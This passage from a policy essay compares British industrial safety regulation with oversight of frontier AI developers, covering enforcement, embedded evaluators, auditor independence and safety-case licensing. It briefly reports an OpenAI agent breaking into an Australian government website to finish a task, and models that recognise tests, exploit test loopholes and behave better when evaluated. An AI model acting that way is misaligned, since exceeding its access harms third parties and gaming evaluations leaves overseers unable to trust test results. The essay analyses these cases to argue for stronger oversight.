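| Getting information | Inspectors can enter, question staff and take documents | Companies must send reports to the state | Commission can demand documents and test models |
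| Order to fix a problem | Improvement notice | None in the state AI laws | Commission can ask for changes and fine a refusal |
| Fine | Unlimited in the higher courts | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million in New York for repeat violations | Up to 3% of turnover |
| Stopping the activity | Prohibition notice or loss of a licence | Export controls | Withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Prison for those responsible | Up to two years | For export offences, not for breaking the state AI laws | None in the AI Act |

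American enforcement has mild measures and severe ones, with very little in between. California cannot order a developer to strengthen weak safeguards if the developer has followed its own framework and filed its reports. By contrast, a British inspector who finds a dangerous machine can issue a notice the same day, whatever the firm's safety policy says.

The American fines are also very small for companies of this size. A hypothetical developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would need less than 11 minutes of revenue to pay California's maximum fine for one violation. The European maximum for the same developer would be $1.5 billion, which could change a decision about whether to delay a model. The American fines may still deter companies more than their size suggests, because a court finding that a company broke safety law would make headlines and help anyone suing it. Inspectors told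 the Robens committee that firms feared bad publicity in the local paper, and an AI company's failures are reported around the world.

The events of June 2026 show that the United States can stop a model quickly when it wants to. That makes the top rung of the ladder more credible than HSE's power to prosecute was in 2006. But companies also need to know what will move them up or down the ladder. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing scheme. A developer that does not know the rules may try harder to please officials than to make its models safer. Officials are also unlikely to force a company to withdraw its best model over a late incident report, so the power does little about the small failures that usually come before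 a large one.

Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of enforced self-regulation would suit AI frameworks well. Under it, a company writes rules for its own circumstances, a regulator approves them, and breaking them has legal consequences. California has adopted the first and last parts but not the approval, so no state official can reject a framework for being too weak.

The European Union has the most complete ladder of enforcement powers on paper, since the Commission can ask questions, test a model, seek changes and impose a serious fine. Britain also had a complete ladder throughout the years Tombs and Whyte studied, but its inspectors used it less and less. The Commission's powers over frontier developers are four months old. Whether companies come to fear those powers will depend on how many staff the AI Office can assign to each case, and on whether European governments worried about falling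 behind in AI let the office use them.

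## Who is able to check a company's safety claims?

A regulator with strong powers can still fail if it cannot find out what companies are doing. Critics of the Robens report complained that self-regulation relied on scarce expertise. This complaint covers three problems: firms may not understand their own risks, the state may have too few inspectors to visit them, and the inspectors who do visit may know less about the danger than the firm does. Hiring more inspectors would solve only the second.

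### Do companies understand their own risks?

The Robens committee wanted to give responsibility to the people who create the risks, which works only if those people can recognise a danger and know what to do about it. *Safety at work: The limits of self-regulation* (Dawson, Clinton and colleagues, 1988) used case studies from the chemical industry, construction and commerce to examine safety committees, the role of inspectors and the law. Sirrs quotes the book's description of the law as "a relatively stable framework" in an economically and politically turbulent period.

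The 1974 Act placed the same general duties on all three industries, but some firms were much better equipped to carry them out. A large chemical company can employ toxicologists and safety engineers, and its plant stays in one place. A building site brings several small contractors together for a few months, and perhaps none of them employs a safety specialist. A shop has fewer serious hazards, so it has less reason to hire one. Goal-setting law requires all of them to work out their own precautions, which is much harder for the small builder. In the 1960s, small factories also reported a lower share of their accidents than large ones did, though ignorance was probably only part of the reason.

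Frontier developers are more like the chemical company, since they are rich and employ many of the world's best AI researchers. But those researchers may be bad at judging whether a model could help a terrorist make a virus. That takes a biologist, and Anthropic uses SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as one of its outside evaluators.

Developers do not always know what their own systems are doing, either. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, a delay that a lack of money cannot explain. The company was running agents billions of times and had no reliable way to notice quickly when one did something seriously wrong.

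### An inspector in every works

In 1970 John Plumbe, the chief inspector of factories, dismissed the idea of stationing an inspector permanently at every factory. Sirrs quotes him as saying it was no more thinkable than making every fifth car on the road a police car. Britain had one inspector for about every 500 factories, so it would have needed about 500 times as many.

In 2004 Prospect, the inspectors' union, recommended a much smaller increase, doubling the number of HSE's field inspectors, and a committee of MPs agreed. But Tombs and Whyte report that HSE's most senior managers were prepared to say they needed no extra resources, and the number of inspectors fell.

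AI is different because there are so few companies to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. A government could station 100 people at each with a staff of 500, fewer than the 666 HSE inspectors who now do the main work of visiting British workplaces. Finding 500 people with the right skills would be hard, but a staff of that size is conceivable.

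Amodei proposed something like this in September 2026. Under his plan, every frontier developer would give a team of outsiders permanent access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea at once, and in November Amodei included it in his proposed law.

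A company makes some of its most important decisions, such as how to train a model and what behaviour to reward, months before release, so a permanent presence inside the company has a large advantage over a last-minute test. Leicht's *Send Them In* therefore proposes that a few outsiders sit in the cafeteria, read the company's internal messages, look through its logs and ask to speak to executives. They might hear about a dangerous plan while there is still time to change it, which a factory inspector who visited once every four years had little hope of doing.

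Plumbe had another objection, which is harder to answer. He thought that if inspectors tried to enforce every rule rigidly, firms would stop asking them for advice and safety would get worse. Embedded evaluators depend even more on people talking to them. If staff believe that every careless remark will end up in a public report, they may hold the important conversations elsewhere. They may also fear for their jobs, especially since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Evaluators will probably learn more if the law protects employees who speak to them.

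In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is a real change, since outsiders usually test a nearly finished model for a short time. But six people cannot follow everything that happens at a company that has recruited thousands. The technical staff Anthropic moved to projects such as alignment in November outnumber the METR team by more than sixteen to one.

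### Can inspectors rely on what companies tell them?

When inspectors are scarce, governments try to send them where they are most needed. The Hampton Review of 2005 recommended that regulators concentrate on the worst offenders and leave alone the firms that had "earned" their "autonomy". Tombs and Whyte pointed out that an inspector needs to know how a firm is performing to decide whether it deserves fewer visits, but a firm that regulates itself can distort or withhold the evidence.

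Suppose a regulator oversees 100 firms, of which 80 are careful and 20 are careless. Each firm writes its own safety report, so 18 of the careless firms send in good reports, as do all the careful ones. If the regulator stops inspecting the firms that sent good reports, it will miss 18 of the 20 careless firms. If it first makes a surprise visit to each firm, and these visits expose nine out of ten careless firms, it will miss only two.

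A regulator can also look for signs of good safety performance that a firm cannot easily fake, such as worker participation and active union membership, which Tombs and Whyte say are consistently linked to it.

Such signs are scarce in AI, where most of what outsiders know about a model's dangers comes from its developer. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei said in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete. Other developers publish much less. The Chinese company DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that the company did not disclose the results. *23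 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that much of the best information about AI's ability to automate AI research remains inside companies, which could leave governments and the public unprepared if progress suddenly speeds up.

Embedded evaluators are meant to narrow this gap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the goal that they understand the company's systems about as well as the company does. The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

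METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over them. But Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

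Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence is good, since a report that helped careless rivals catch up would make everyone less safe. But withholding it also suits Anthropic commercially, and readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence needed protection. Readers who once had to trust Anthropic's account of its own research can now rely on METR's, which is better because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but they still cannot check the reasoning themselves.

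A government evaluator could reduce this problem, because officials can read commercial secrets without publishing them. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to its AI Safety Institute, and Britain has the UK AI Security Institute. Both test frontier models. Amodei proposes embedding people inside every developer, but neither body does this. Both also compete for staff with the companies they test, which can pay much more.

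The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. For example, if CAISI had two teams that each needed 20 days per evaluation, and five developers submitted models on the same day, it would finish only two evaluations before a 30-day deadline. The other three developers could then release their models without a completed evaluation and still comply with the rule.

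### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses?

Anthropic's other main evaluator is Accenture, a large consulting firm. Under an agreement announced in September 2026, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models, try to bypass their safeguards and assess their alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

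That averages $200 million a year for each company. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would earn this in about a day and a half, but it would be a very valuable contract for most auditors. Not all of the money will be fees, and Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's business. Still, an auditor has a reason to be lenient if losing the client would hurt it more than it would hurt the client. Accenture also helps companies and governments adopt AI, so a report that frightened customers away from AI could reduce demand for that work.

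When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The company also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

An auditor's independence depends as much on who chooses the auditor as on who pays. Even if auditors were paid from a common fund, a developer that was free to pick its own could shop around for a friendly one. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic appoints the outside experts who review its risk reports. It says they will know the field well, have reason to be candid, have no major conflicts of interest, and see the reports with few or no redactions. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. The companies that have promised the White House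 that they will hire outside auditors by the end of December will presumably choose their own too.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hires an auditor | The company | The company | The auditor may want to keep the client |
| Common fund | All developers | An independent body | Someone has to create the body and keep it independent |
| Government evaluation | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The government | Depends on budgets, politics and the state's ability to hire experts |

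The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standards of independence for accountants.

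The most serious problem is authority. Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. A law of the kind Amodei wants could fix this and also make other developers accept evaluators, even developers that would never volunteer.

The social ties are harder to avoid. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of them have worked together, studied together or shared an office. Excluding everyone with such ties would make evaluators more independent but less able to understand what they saw. METR's record also counts in its favour, because it has twice said things that an evaluator wanting only to please Anthropic would not have said. It said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a danger threshold before Anthropic did, and in November it said openly that the company had removed most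 of its best evidence.

Because there are so few AI developers, the government could check their safety claims itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that this could be faster and more independent than creating a private auditing industry from scratch. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for something in between, asking governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and make sure they have money and access. Relying on the state alone is risky, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive lost inspectors for years while its legal powers stayed the same. Having both government and private evaluators, with separate funding, would be safer because political pressure on the government's team would not affect the private team in the same way.

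Passing an audit should not excuse a company that causes harm, no matter who does the audit. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. If courts accepted a passed audit as a defence, developers would have an even stronger reason to seek a lenient auditor.

### What if nobody can measure the danger?

Honest auditors with full access still need a way to tell whether a model is dangerous. A factory inspector can see that a machine has no guard and measure the dust in the air. For some of the worst risks from AI, no test gives a clear answer, and more inspectors or better access won't produce one.

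Anthropic calls this problem a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biological weapons as the example. Its testers can quickly check whether a model knows a lot of biology. When models failed these tests, the company could argue that they would be little help to someone trying to make a weapon. By February 2026 its models passed most of the tests, so the company could no longer make that argument. But passing does not show that the danger is high, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

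The obvious next step is to watch people do real laboratory work with a model's help. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so a trial that finds little danger offers limited reassurance about the models people are using by then.

In 2025, several companies added safeguards when their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Such caution is much harder to sustain when the safeguards are expensive, because those who would pay for them can fairly say that nobody has shown they are needed.

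Tests of how a model behaves have a different weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Factory inspectors arrived without warning so that managers had no time to tidy up, but surprise is much less useful in testing a model if the model can detect the test while it is running.

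Rare misbehaviour would be difficult to catch even if models couldn't recognise tests. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. Evaluators who give it 1,000 realistic tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model recognises 900 of those tasks as tests and always behaves well in them, evaluators can catch the harm in only the other 100, and the chance of missing it rises to 99%. Yet if customers give the model ten million tasks a day, it will cause serious harm about 1,000 times a day.

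*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* describes an Anthropic experiment on how much a model's awareness of testing affects its behaviour. Researchers suppressed the patterns inside Claude Opus 4.6 that represent the idea that it is being evaluated. The model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results barely changed. This suggests that ordinary tests make the model look somewhat safer than it is. But the explanation may be more innocent. If the model recognises malicious requests partly by noticing that they look artificial, suppressing that suspicion would make it worse at spotting real criminals as well as testers.

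The experiment is encouraging because it shows that researchers can sometimes find problems that a model's good behaviour hides. Doing so requires access to the model's internal workings, which is another reason to let evaluators inside the company. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. If two teams get different results from the same test, a company can choose the result it prefers.

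A correct result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains that a model can do more when its users give it tools and memory, let it reason for longer or have it attempt a problem many times. An evaluator who tests a model in March cannot try software built around it in June, so evaluators need to keep watching after release. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI in use and found that companies already operate the basic technology for fifteen of them. That finding holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not highly capable attackers. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

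METR's work at Anthropic shows how far access can go towards solving these problems. Its team saw evidence that the public could not, and asked how much AI was speeding up research at the company, which might seem an easier question than predicting a biological attack. With this access, the evaluators largely caught up with what the company knew, but METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together.

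## Where does the comparison between factories and AI developers break down?

The Robens committee could count the workplace deaths it wanted to prevent, so anyone could see within a few years whether they were falling. The gravest harms that AI safety frameworks cover, such as an engineered pandemic, have not happened, and nobody wants them to happen often enough to provide similar evidence. AI developers also differ from factories in several other ways, most of which make self-regulation look riskier for AI, though a few weaken the case for strict rules.

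### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose every year carries the same unknown chance, *p*, of an AI catastrophe. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* if it would produce *n* years without a catastrophe less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which makes *p* roughly 3/*n* once *n* is above ten or so.

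| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual risk that fits the record |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Safety frameworks have existed for little more than three years, without a catastrophe. On that record alone, the annual risk of one could still be as high as 63%. Almost everyone thinks it is lower, but because of other evidence. It would take three centuries without a catastrophe to show from the record that the risk was below 1% a year. Both figures also depend on the risk staying constant, but new models are more capable than old ones, so safe years with old models are weak evidence about new ones.

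Even real disasters may be too few to show whether stricter rules work. In *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, the sociologist Hopkins (2013) gives the figures for North Sea oil. A Norwegian rig capsized in 1980, killing 123 people, and fire destroyed the British platform Piper Alpha in 1988, killing 167. Both countries then brought in stricter rules, and neither had another disaster on that scale in the next 25 years. At the earlier rate there would have been six. But if the risk had stayed the same for all 33 years, the chance of both disasters falling in the first eight would still have been (8/33)², or about 6%. Measuring the earlier rate from one disaster to the other also exaggerates it. Hopkins supports the stricter rules but agrees that the numbers are too small to be conclusive.

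Chemical plants have the same problem. In 2000/01 there were four major accidents at the British sites covered by the main rules on chemical disasters, none of which killed or seriously injured anyone, according to WiredGov's *Four major accidents at major hazard sites in 2000/01* (2003). Hopkins quotes researchers who evaluated those rules for HSE in 2006 and "found no direct evidence" that the rules were reducing the risk. They said they had not expected to find any, because the accidents were so rare.

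Figures that are easier to collect, such as injury rates, can be poor measures of the risk of a major accident. The European Commission once estimated that the stricter North Sea rules had halved this risk, because injuries and deaths offshore had halved. Hopkins rejects this reasoning because companies that suffer disasters have often had very low injury rates. Between 2007 and 2009, reported injuries were about twice as common on Norwegian installations as on American ones, but the Norwegian installations had fewer fires, collisions and losses of control over wells. Preventing falls and cuts is a different job from preventing explosions. Similarly, a chatbot that is reliably polite and accurate may still be able to help someone make a weapon.

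Hopkins thinks oil and gas leaks are a better measure because a leak can lead to a disaster. The more serious leaks in British waters fell by at least half after the rules changed in 1992. The nearest equivalent for AI may be incidents in which agents get around their restrictions. A fall in the published number of these incidents would be reassuring only if developers had to report every one.

The rarity of catastrophes strengthens the case against self-regulation, because a reckless company may look exactly like a careful one for years. It also makes regulation harder to defend, because supporters cannot point to a falling death toll to show that their rules work.

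### Harms that cannot be undone and hazards that nobody has mastered

Much of British safety law developed by trial and error. Parliament changed the law after disasters like Aberfan, and fewer people died the next time. This was a cruel way to learn, but it was possible because a factory or colliery accident harms only a small part of the population. A virus made with a model's help could spread around the world, and a developer cannot recall a model whose weights thousands of people have copied. If the first serious mistake could be irreversible, it makes less sense to let companies try their own methods and tighten the law only after a failure.

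Factories also had remedies known to work. An engineer who fits a guard to a press can be confident that it will keep fingers out. British courts use such knowledge to decide what is "reasonably practicable", often by looking at good practice in the industry. AI developers have far fewer settled practices for a court to look at.

This second difference supports both flexibility and outside oversight. If nobody knows the best way to control a risk, developers need freedom to experiment with methods. The Robens committee took a similar view of university research laboratories. In its report (House of Commons papers, 1972), it described research as "by definition concerned with unknown factors" and warned against standards that would impede it. But the committee still wanted the national authority to approve a code of practice for laboratories and supervise its use. Not knowing which methods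 work is also a poor reason to let a company decide alone that its own are good enough.

### Fast progress and software that breaks the rules

The difference that most helps defenders of self-regulation is how fast AI advances. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents now manage much longer tasks, so detailed rules about testing could quickly go out of date.

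But a company's own safety assessments go out of date too, and outsiders have less time to discover that one was wrong. That makes it more important for an outsider to have the power to stop the company.

AI systems can also act on their own. Unlike a factory press, which cannot remove its own guard, an AI agent can get around its restrictions, as OpenAI's did when it broke into the Australian Medicare portal. The Robens committee assumed that the people who created a risk could control it. But a developer may sincerely intend to follow its safety framework, and its software may still do something the framework was supposed to prevent.

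The factory workers whom Nichols and Armstrong studied ignored safety rules to keep production going, much as an AI agent might break into a website to finish its task. But the workers risked injuring their own hands, which gave them a reason to be careful that an agent lacks. A foreman can also watch a few hundred factory workers, while a developer may run agents billions of times. On balance, these differences strengthen the case against self-regulation, because the good intentions of a company's leaders guarantee even less at an AI developer than they did in a factory.

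### Governments that want the technology

Many American and Chinese officials fear that a rival's lead in AI would decide a war, and a government that believes this will hesitate to slow down its own companies. British ministers in the 1960s worried that foreign factories were more productive, but they did not see a rival's lead in an industry such as felt hat making as a military threat of that kind.

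Rivalry between states weakens the case for strict national rules, but it does little to strengthen the case for self-regulation, because a company that holds back voluntarily gives foreign rivals the same opening as one that holds back by law. An international agreement is the better answer, and industrial safety has precedents for one. *Major Hazards* (Williams, 1992), a history by an HSE official, describes a convention on cross-border industrial accidents that countries from Eastern and Western Europe signed in Helsinki in 1992. However, those countries were not giving up any military advantage, and they negotiated after the Cold War had ended.

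Governments also buy AI for their offices and armed forces, so a regulator might have to stop a product that another part of the state depends on. Britain has had similar conflicts of interest. The state both owned and inspected the coal mines, and the Department of Energy promoted North Sea oil while also overseeing safety on the platforms. Whyte (1999) argues in *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety* that the government's wish to extract oil quickly helps explain why the industry had a separate safety system. According to the minister, the Piper Alpha inquiry found no evidence that the department had put production before safety. The inquiry still recommended moving responsibility for safety to HSE.

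Governments that buy or promote AI are less trustworthy as regulators, but that doesn't make self-regulation any better. It is a reason to give the job of regulating to a body that does neither. A government can also demand safer products as a customer, but only if it is willing to buy from another supplier.

### Robens' exception for great dangers

The comparison so far has been with ordinary factories, but Britain has never regulated its most dangerous industries the way it regulates those. In 1972 an inspector might visit a factory once in four years, while inspectors visited most nuclear installations every month and some mines every week. Nuclear sites, explosives factories and petrol stores already needed licences.

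Some witnesses asked the Robens committee to extend licensing much further, for instance to every works manager. The committee refused for three reasons. Licensing works only where officials can closely define the circumstances, because general criteria mean little in practice. It also takes a lot of staff, and it can encourage the idea that the licensing authority, rather than the company, is responsible for controlling the danger.

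The committee nevertheless called licensing "a tight means of control and a powerful sanction against abuse". It wanted licences mainly for high-hazard installations, such as large stores of dangerous chemicals, and for particularly hazardous work such as demolition. It also asked for "special arrangements" to control large-scale hazards to the public. Anyone who cites Robens in favour of self-regulation for AI should therefore explain why a frontier model is more like a felt-hat factory than a chemical store.

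### Flixborough and Piper Alpha

On 1 June 1974, two months before the 1974 Act became law, a chemical plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire exploded. Williams blames a badly designed modification, which failed and released a cloud of flammable vapour. The explosion killed 28 people and damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories. It happened at a weekend, and the former HSE officials Ashton, Myers and colleagues note that more people would probably have died on a weekday.

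HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* records that nobody pressure-tested the new pipework after installing it. The plant's designers had also not considered that a major disaster could happen in an instant. The official inquiry concluded that the modification had destroyed the integrity of "a well-designed and constructed plant", according to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*. Others suspected that water had mixed with the hot chemical and caused a sudden rise in pressure, and HSE was still paying for experiments on that theory in 2000. When disasters are rare, experts may argue for decades about what caused one.

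A committee of experts then worked out a strategy to find the dangerous sites, make their operators prevent accidents, and limit the damage if prevention failed. From 1982, companies had to notify HSE if they held more than a set quantity of certain substances. From 1984, ten years after the explosion, those with the greatest hazards also had to write a safety report describing what could go wrong and how they would prevent it.

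These rules did not cover oil platforms. On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha started fires that gas from connected pipelines kept feeding. Government inspectors had visited only weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". The opposition spokesman Frank Dobson told Parliament that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations (Hansard, 1990). The minister replied that it had 60 inspectors by then, but did not say how many worked in the field.

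The department had also prosecuted the platform's operator, Occidental, after a worker died in 1987, and had identified faults in the way the company authorised maintenance work. Similar faults contributed to the disaster the following year. Cullen decided that more visits of the same kind would not be enough, and he wanted each company to prove that it was managing its dangers properly.

### How a permissioning regime works

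According to HSE's *Permissioning and licensing*, companies need permission for work in which an accident could kill several people or do widespread harm to health. For example, stripping asbestos requires a licence, and an oil platform requires a safety case that HSE has accepted.

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough to operate. The company identifies every way a major accident could happen, chooses controls for each one and explains its choices. HSE staff question the assumptions and can reject the case. A new platform cannot start work until they accept it. They then visit to check that the controls it describes exist and are working, and the company must update the case at least every five years. In the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010), a North Sea veteran said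 this was "harder on the well operator" than following rules, because the company had to work out for itself what could happen.

The company still designs its own precautions, so this is a form of self-regulation backed by law. AI developers already write similar arguments about the risks of their models. The main difference is that they decide for themselves whether those arguments are good enough.

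Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining “Safety Case”*, uses the 2006 crash of a British military Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan to show what can go wrong without an outside judge. The air force had approved the aircraft's safety case internally, and no external regulator had examined it. The document missed the hazards that caused the crash. A later review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Hopkins concludes that safety cases have worked well only where the regulator is competent, independent and well funded. He also thinks a safety case regime needs a general legal duty to reduce risk and a role for the workforce.

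### Did it work?

The best evidence that companies changed their behaviour comes from a survey of chemical sites that had recently come under the rules. HSE's *Safety report regime* found that 90% had changed their arrangements for major accidents because of the rules. Some 55% said that without the rules the changes would not have happened or would have taken much longer. Only half of the 303 sites replied, but companies had little reason to exaggerate the benefits of a law that cost them a lot. HSE's researchers thought the rules' value for money was "finely balanced".

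The offshore regime had a less impressive start. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, companies could not finish all the necessary improvements before the November 1995 deadline, so HSE accepted many safety cases on the basis that work would continue. This compromise was practical, but it allowed platforms to operate before companies had reduced their risks as far as the law required.

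Whyte interviewed offshore workers, managers and inspectors in the 1990s and concluded that the new system had failed to protect the workforce. The industry had begun a cost-cutting campaign in 1993, and Whyte thought HSE had let the system deteriorate under that pressure. He and Tombs later developed this idea, which they called regulatory degradation. Woolfson wrote in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered* that the rate of deaths and serious injuries had not significantly improved since Piper Alpha. The European Commission later found a large improvement, but over a longer period. By Hopkins's argument, neither finding shows whether another Piper Alpha had become less likely.

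*Lessons from the North Sea*, by the American law professor Steinzor (2011), opposed bringing safety cases to the United States after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. She pointed out that BP, which was responsible for the well, had long experience of the British safety case system. The disaster happened under American rules that did not require a safety case, which weakens this evidence. But BP also fell short in Britain. Hazards reports that HSE ordered the company to correct a lack of safety checks in the North Sea by May 2011.

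Steinzor also objected that offshore safety cases are confidential and that HSE tolerates too much risk. HSE's guidance capped each worker's risk of death at 1 in 1,000 per year. On a platform with 200 workers, that would mean one death every five years on average. Companies must reduce the risk further if they reasonably can. Even so, the cap would be absurd for AI, because a model that exposed all eight billion people to the same risk would kill eight million a year on average.

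Her objection to secrecy matters for AI too, but governments can use permissioning without secrecy. By 1992 the European Commission was proposing to publish the parts of chemical plants' safety reports that concerned people living nearby. AI developers already publish more about their models than oil companies do about their platforms.

The cost of good inspectors may be the greatest obstacle. The Los Angeles Times reported that by 2010 Britain had about one inspector for every three offshore installations, while the United States had one for every 56. Steinzor doubted that American politicians would ever pay for enough inspectors. This obstacle is smaller for AI because there are so few frontier developers.

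### Which parts would suit AI?

| Part of the regime | A version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities of dangerous substances decide who needs permission | The computing power used to train a model, or its measured abilities | A model below the limit may still be dangerous |
| The company argues that its installation is safe enough | The developer argues that its model and safeguards are safe enough | For some risks, nobody knows what a convincing argument would look like |
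| The regulator must accept the argument before work starts | The regulator must accept it before the developer uses the model internally | Every delay is costly in a close race |
| Inspectors check the installation against the document | Evaluators inside the company check that the safeguards work | Experts are scarce |
| The company updates its case at least every five years | The developer updates it whenever the model, its tools or its uses change significantly | The regulator would be reviewing cases constantly |

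Developers would have to get permission earlier than a model's release, because an AI system can do harm while only its developer is using it, as OpenAI's internal agent did in Australia.

Thresholds for AI rules would also need care. European governments limited the chemical rules to larger quantities so as not to overstretch their resources, and Williams warns that a major accident could still happen at a smaller site. The governments changed some of the limits after the Bhopal gas disaster in India, and extended the rules to many more chemical stores after a Swiss warehouse fire. A limit based on computing power could also miss dangerous models, since Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. It would be better to combine such a limit with tests of what models can do, and to let the regulator change both quickly.

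### The case against licensing AI

Opponents of licensing can cite Robens' objection that licensing works only where officials can closely define the circumstances. An oil platform does one job in one place, and engineers know most of the ways it can explode. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and drafts letters for millions of people. No developer could list everything that might go wrong, and a regulator that required such a list would get a long document of little use.

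Opponents also argue that the worst risks are too speculative. Britain introduced safety cases for oil platforms after 167 people died on one. For AI, officials would be choosing remedies for disasters that may never happen, and a bad choice could be hard to reverse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. Licensing could also delay benefits such as new medicines and protect rich companies from small competitors, which cannot afford hundreds of pages of safety analysis.

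The first argument is strong against licensing every use of AI, but much weaker against licensing aimed at a few severe dangers. Chemicals are general-purpose too, since a company can turn the same substance into many products, but the rules on major accidents mainly cover how much of it is on the site and how it could escape. An AI regulator could likewise assess only the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and only at the companies with the most capable models, so small competitors would need no licence.

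The chemical industry's history also shows that a danger can look speculative until shortly before it kills people. Williams writes that Britain had been free from major industrial accidents for many years, presumably meaning chemical accidents. But the chief inspector of factories had warned about them in his reports for 1967 and 1971, partly because he had seen what was happening abroad. The chemical plant at Flixborough exploded three years after the second warning. People remember this warning because it came true, and officials have surely worried about other disasters that never happened.

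Some AI risks are less speculative than others. OpenAI has already rated one of its models "Critical" for hacking ability, so a regulator would have something definite to examine. The evidence that a model could escape human control and cause a catastrophe is much less direct.

Trout calls AI a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to control while it is new, when people know least about its effects. Trout finds insurance attractive partly because an insurer can adjust its price and conditions as the evidence improves. A regulator could do something similar by accepting a safety case for a limited time, or on condition that the developer kept the model inside the company until there was better evidence.

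When nobody can yet measure a risk, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Under a permissioning regime, a developer that could not make a convincing case for safety would have to wait, even if its model was in fact harmless, whereas a voluntary framework lets it go ahead while the evidence is unclear, even if the model is in fact dangerous. Waiting unnecessarily could cost the company billions of dollars and deprive its customers of a useful product for some months. Releasing a dangerous model could do far more harm, mostly to people who had no say in the decision.
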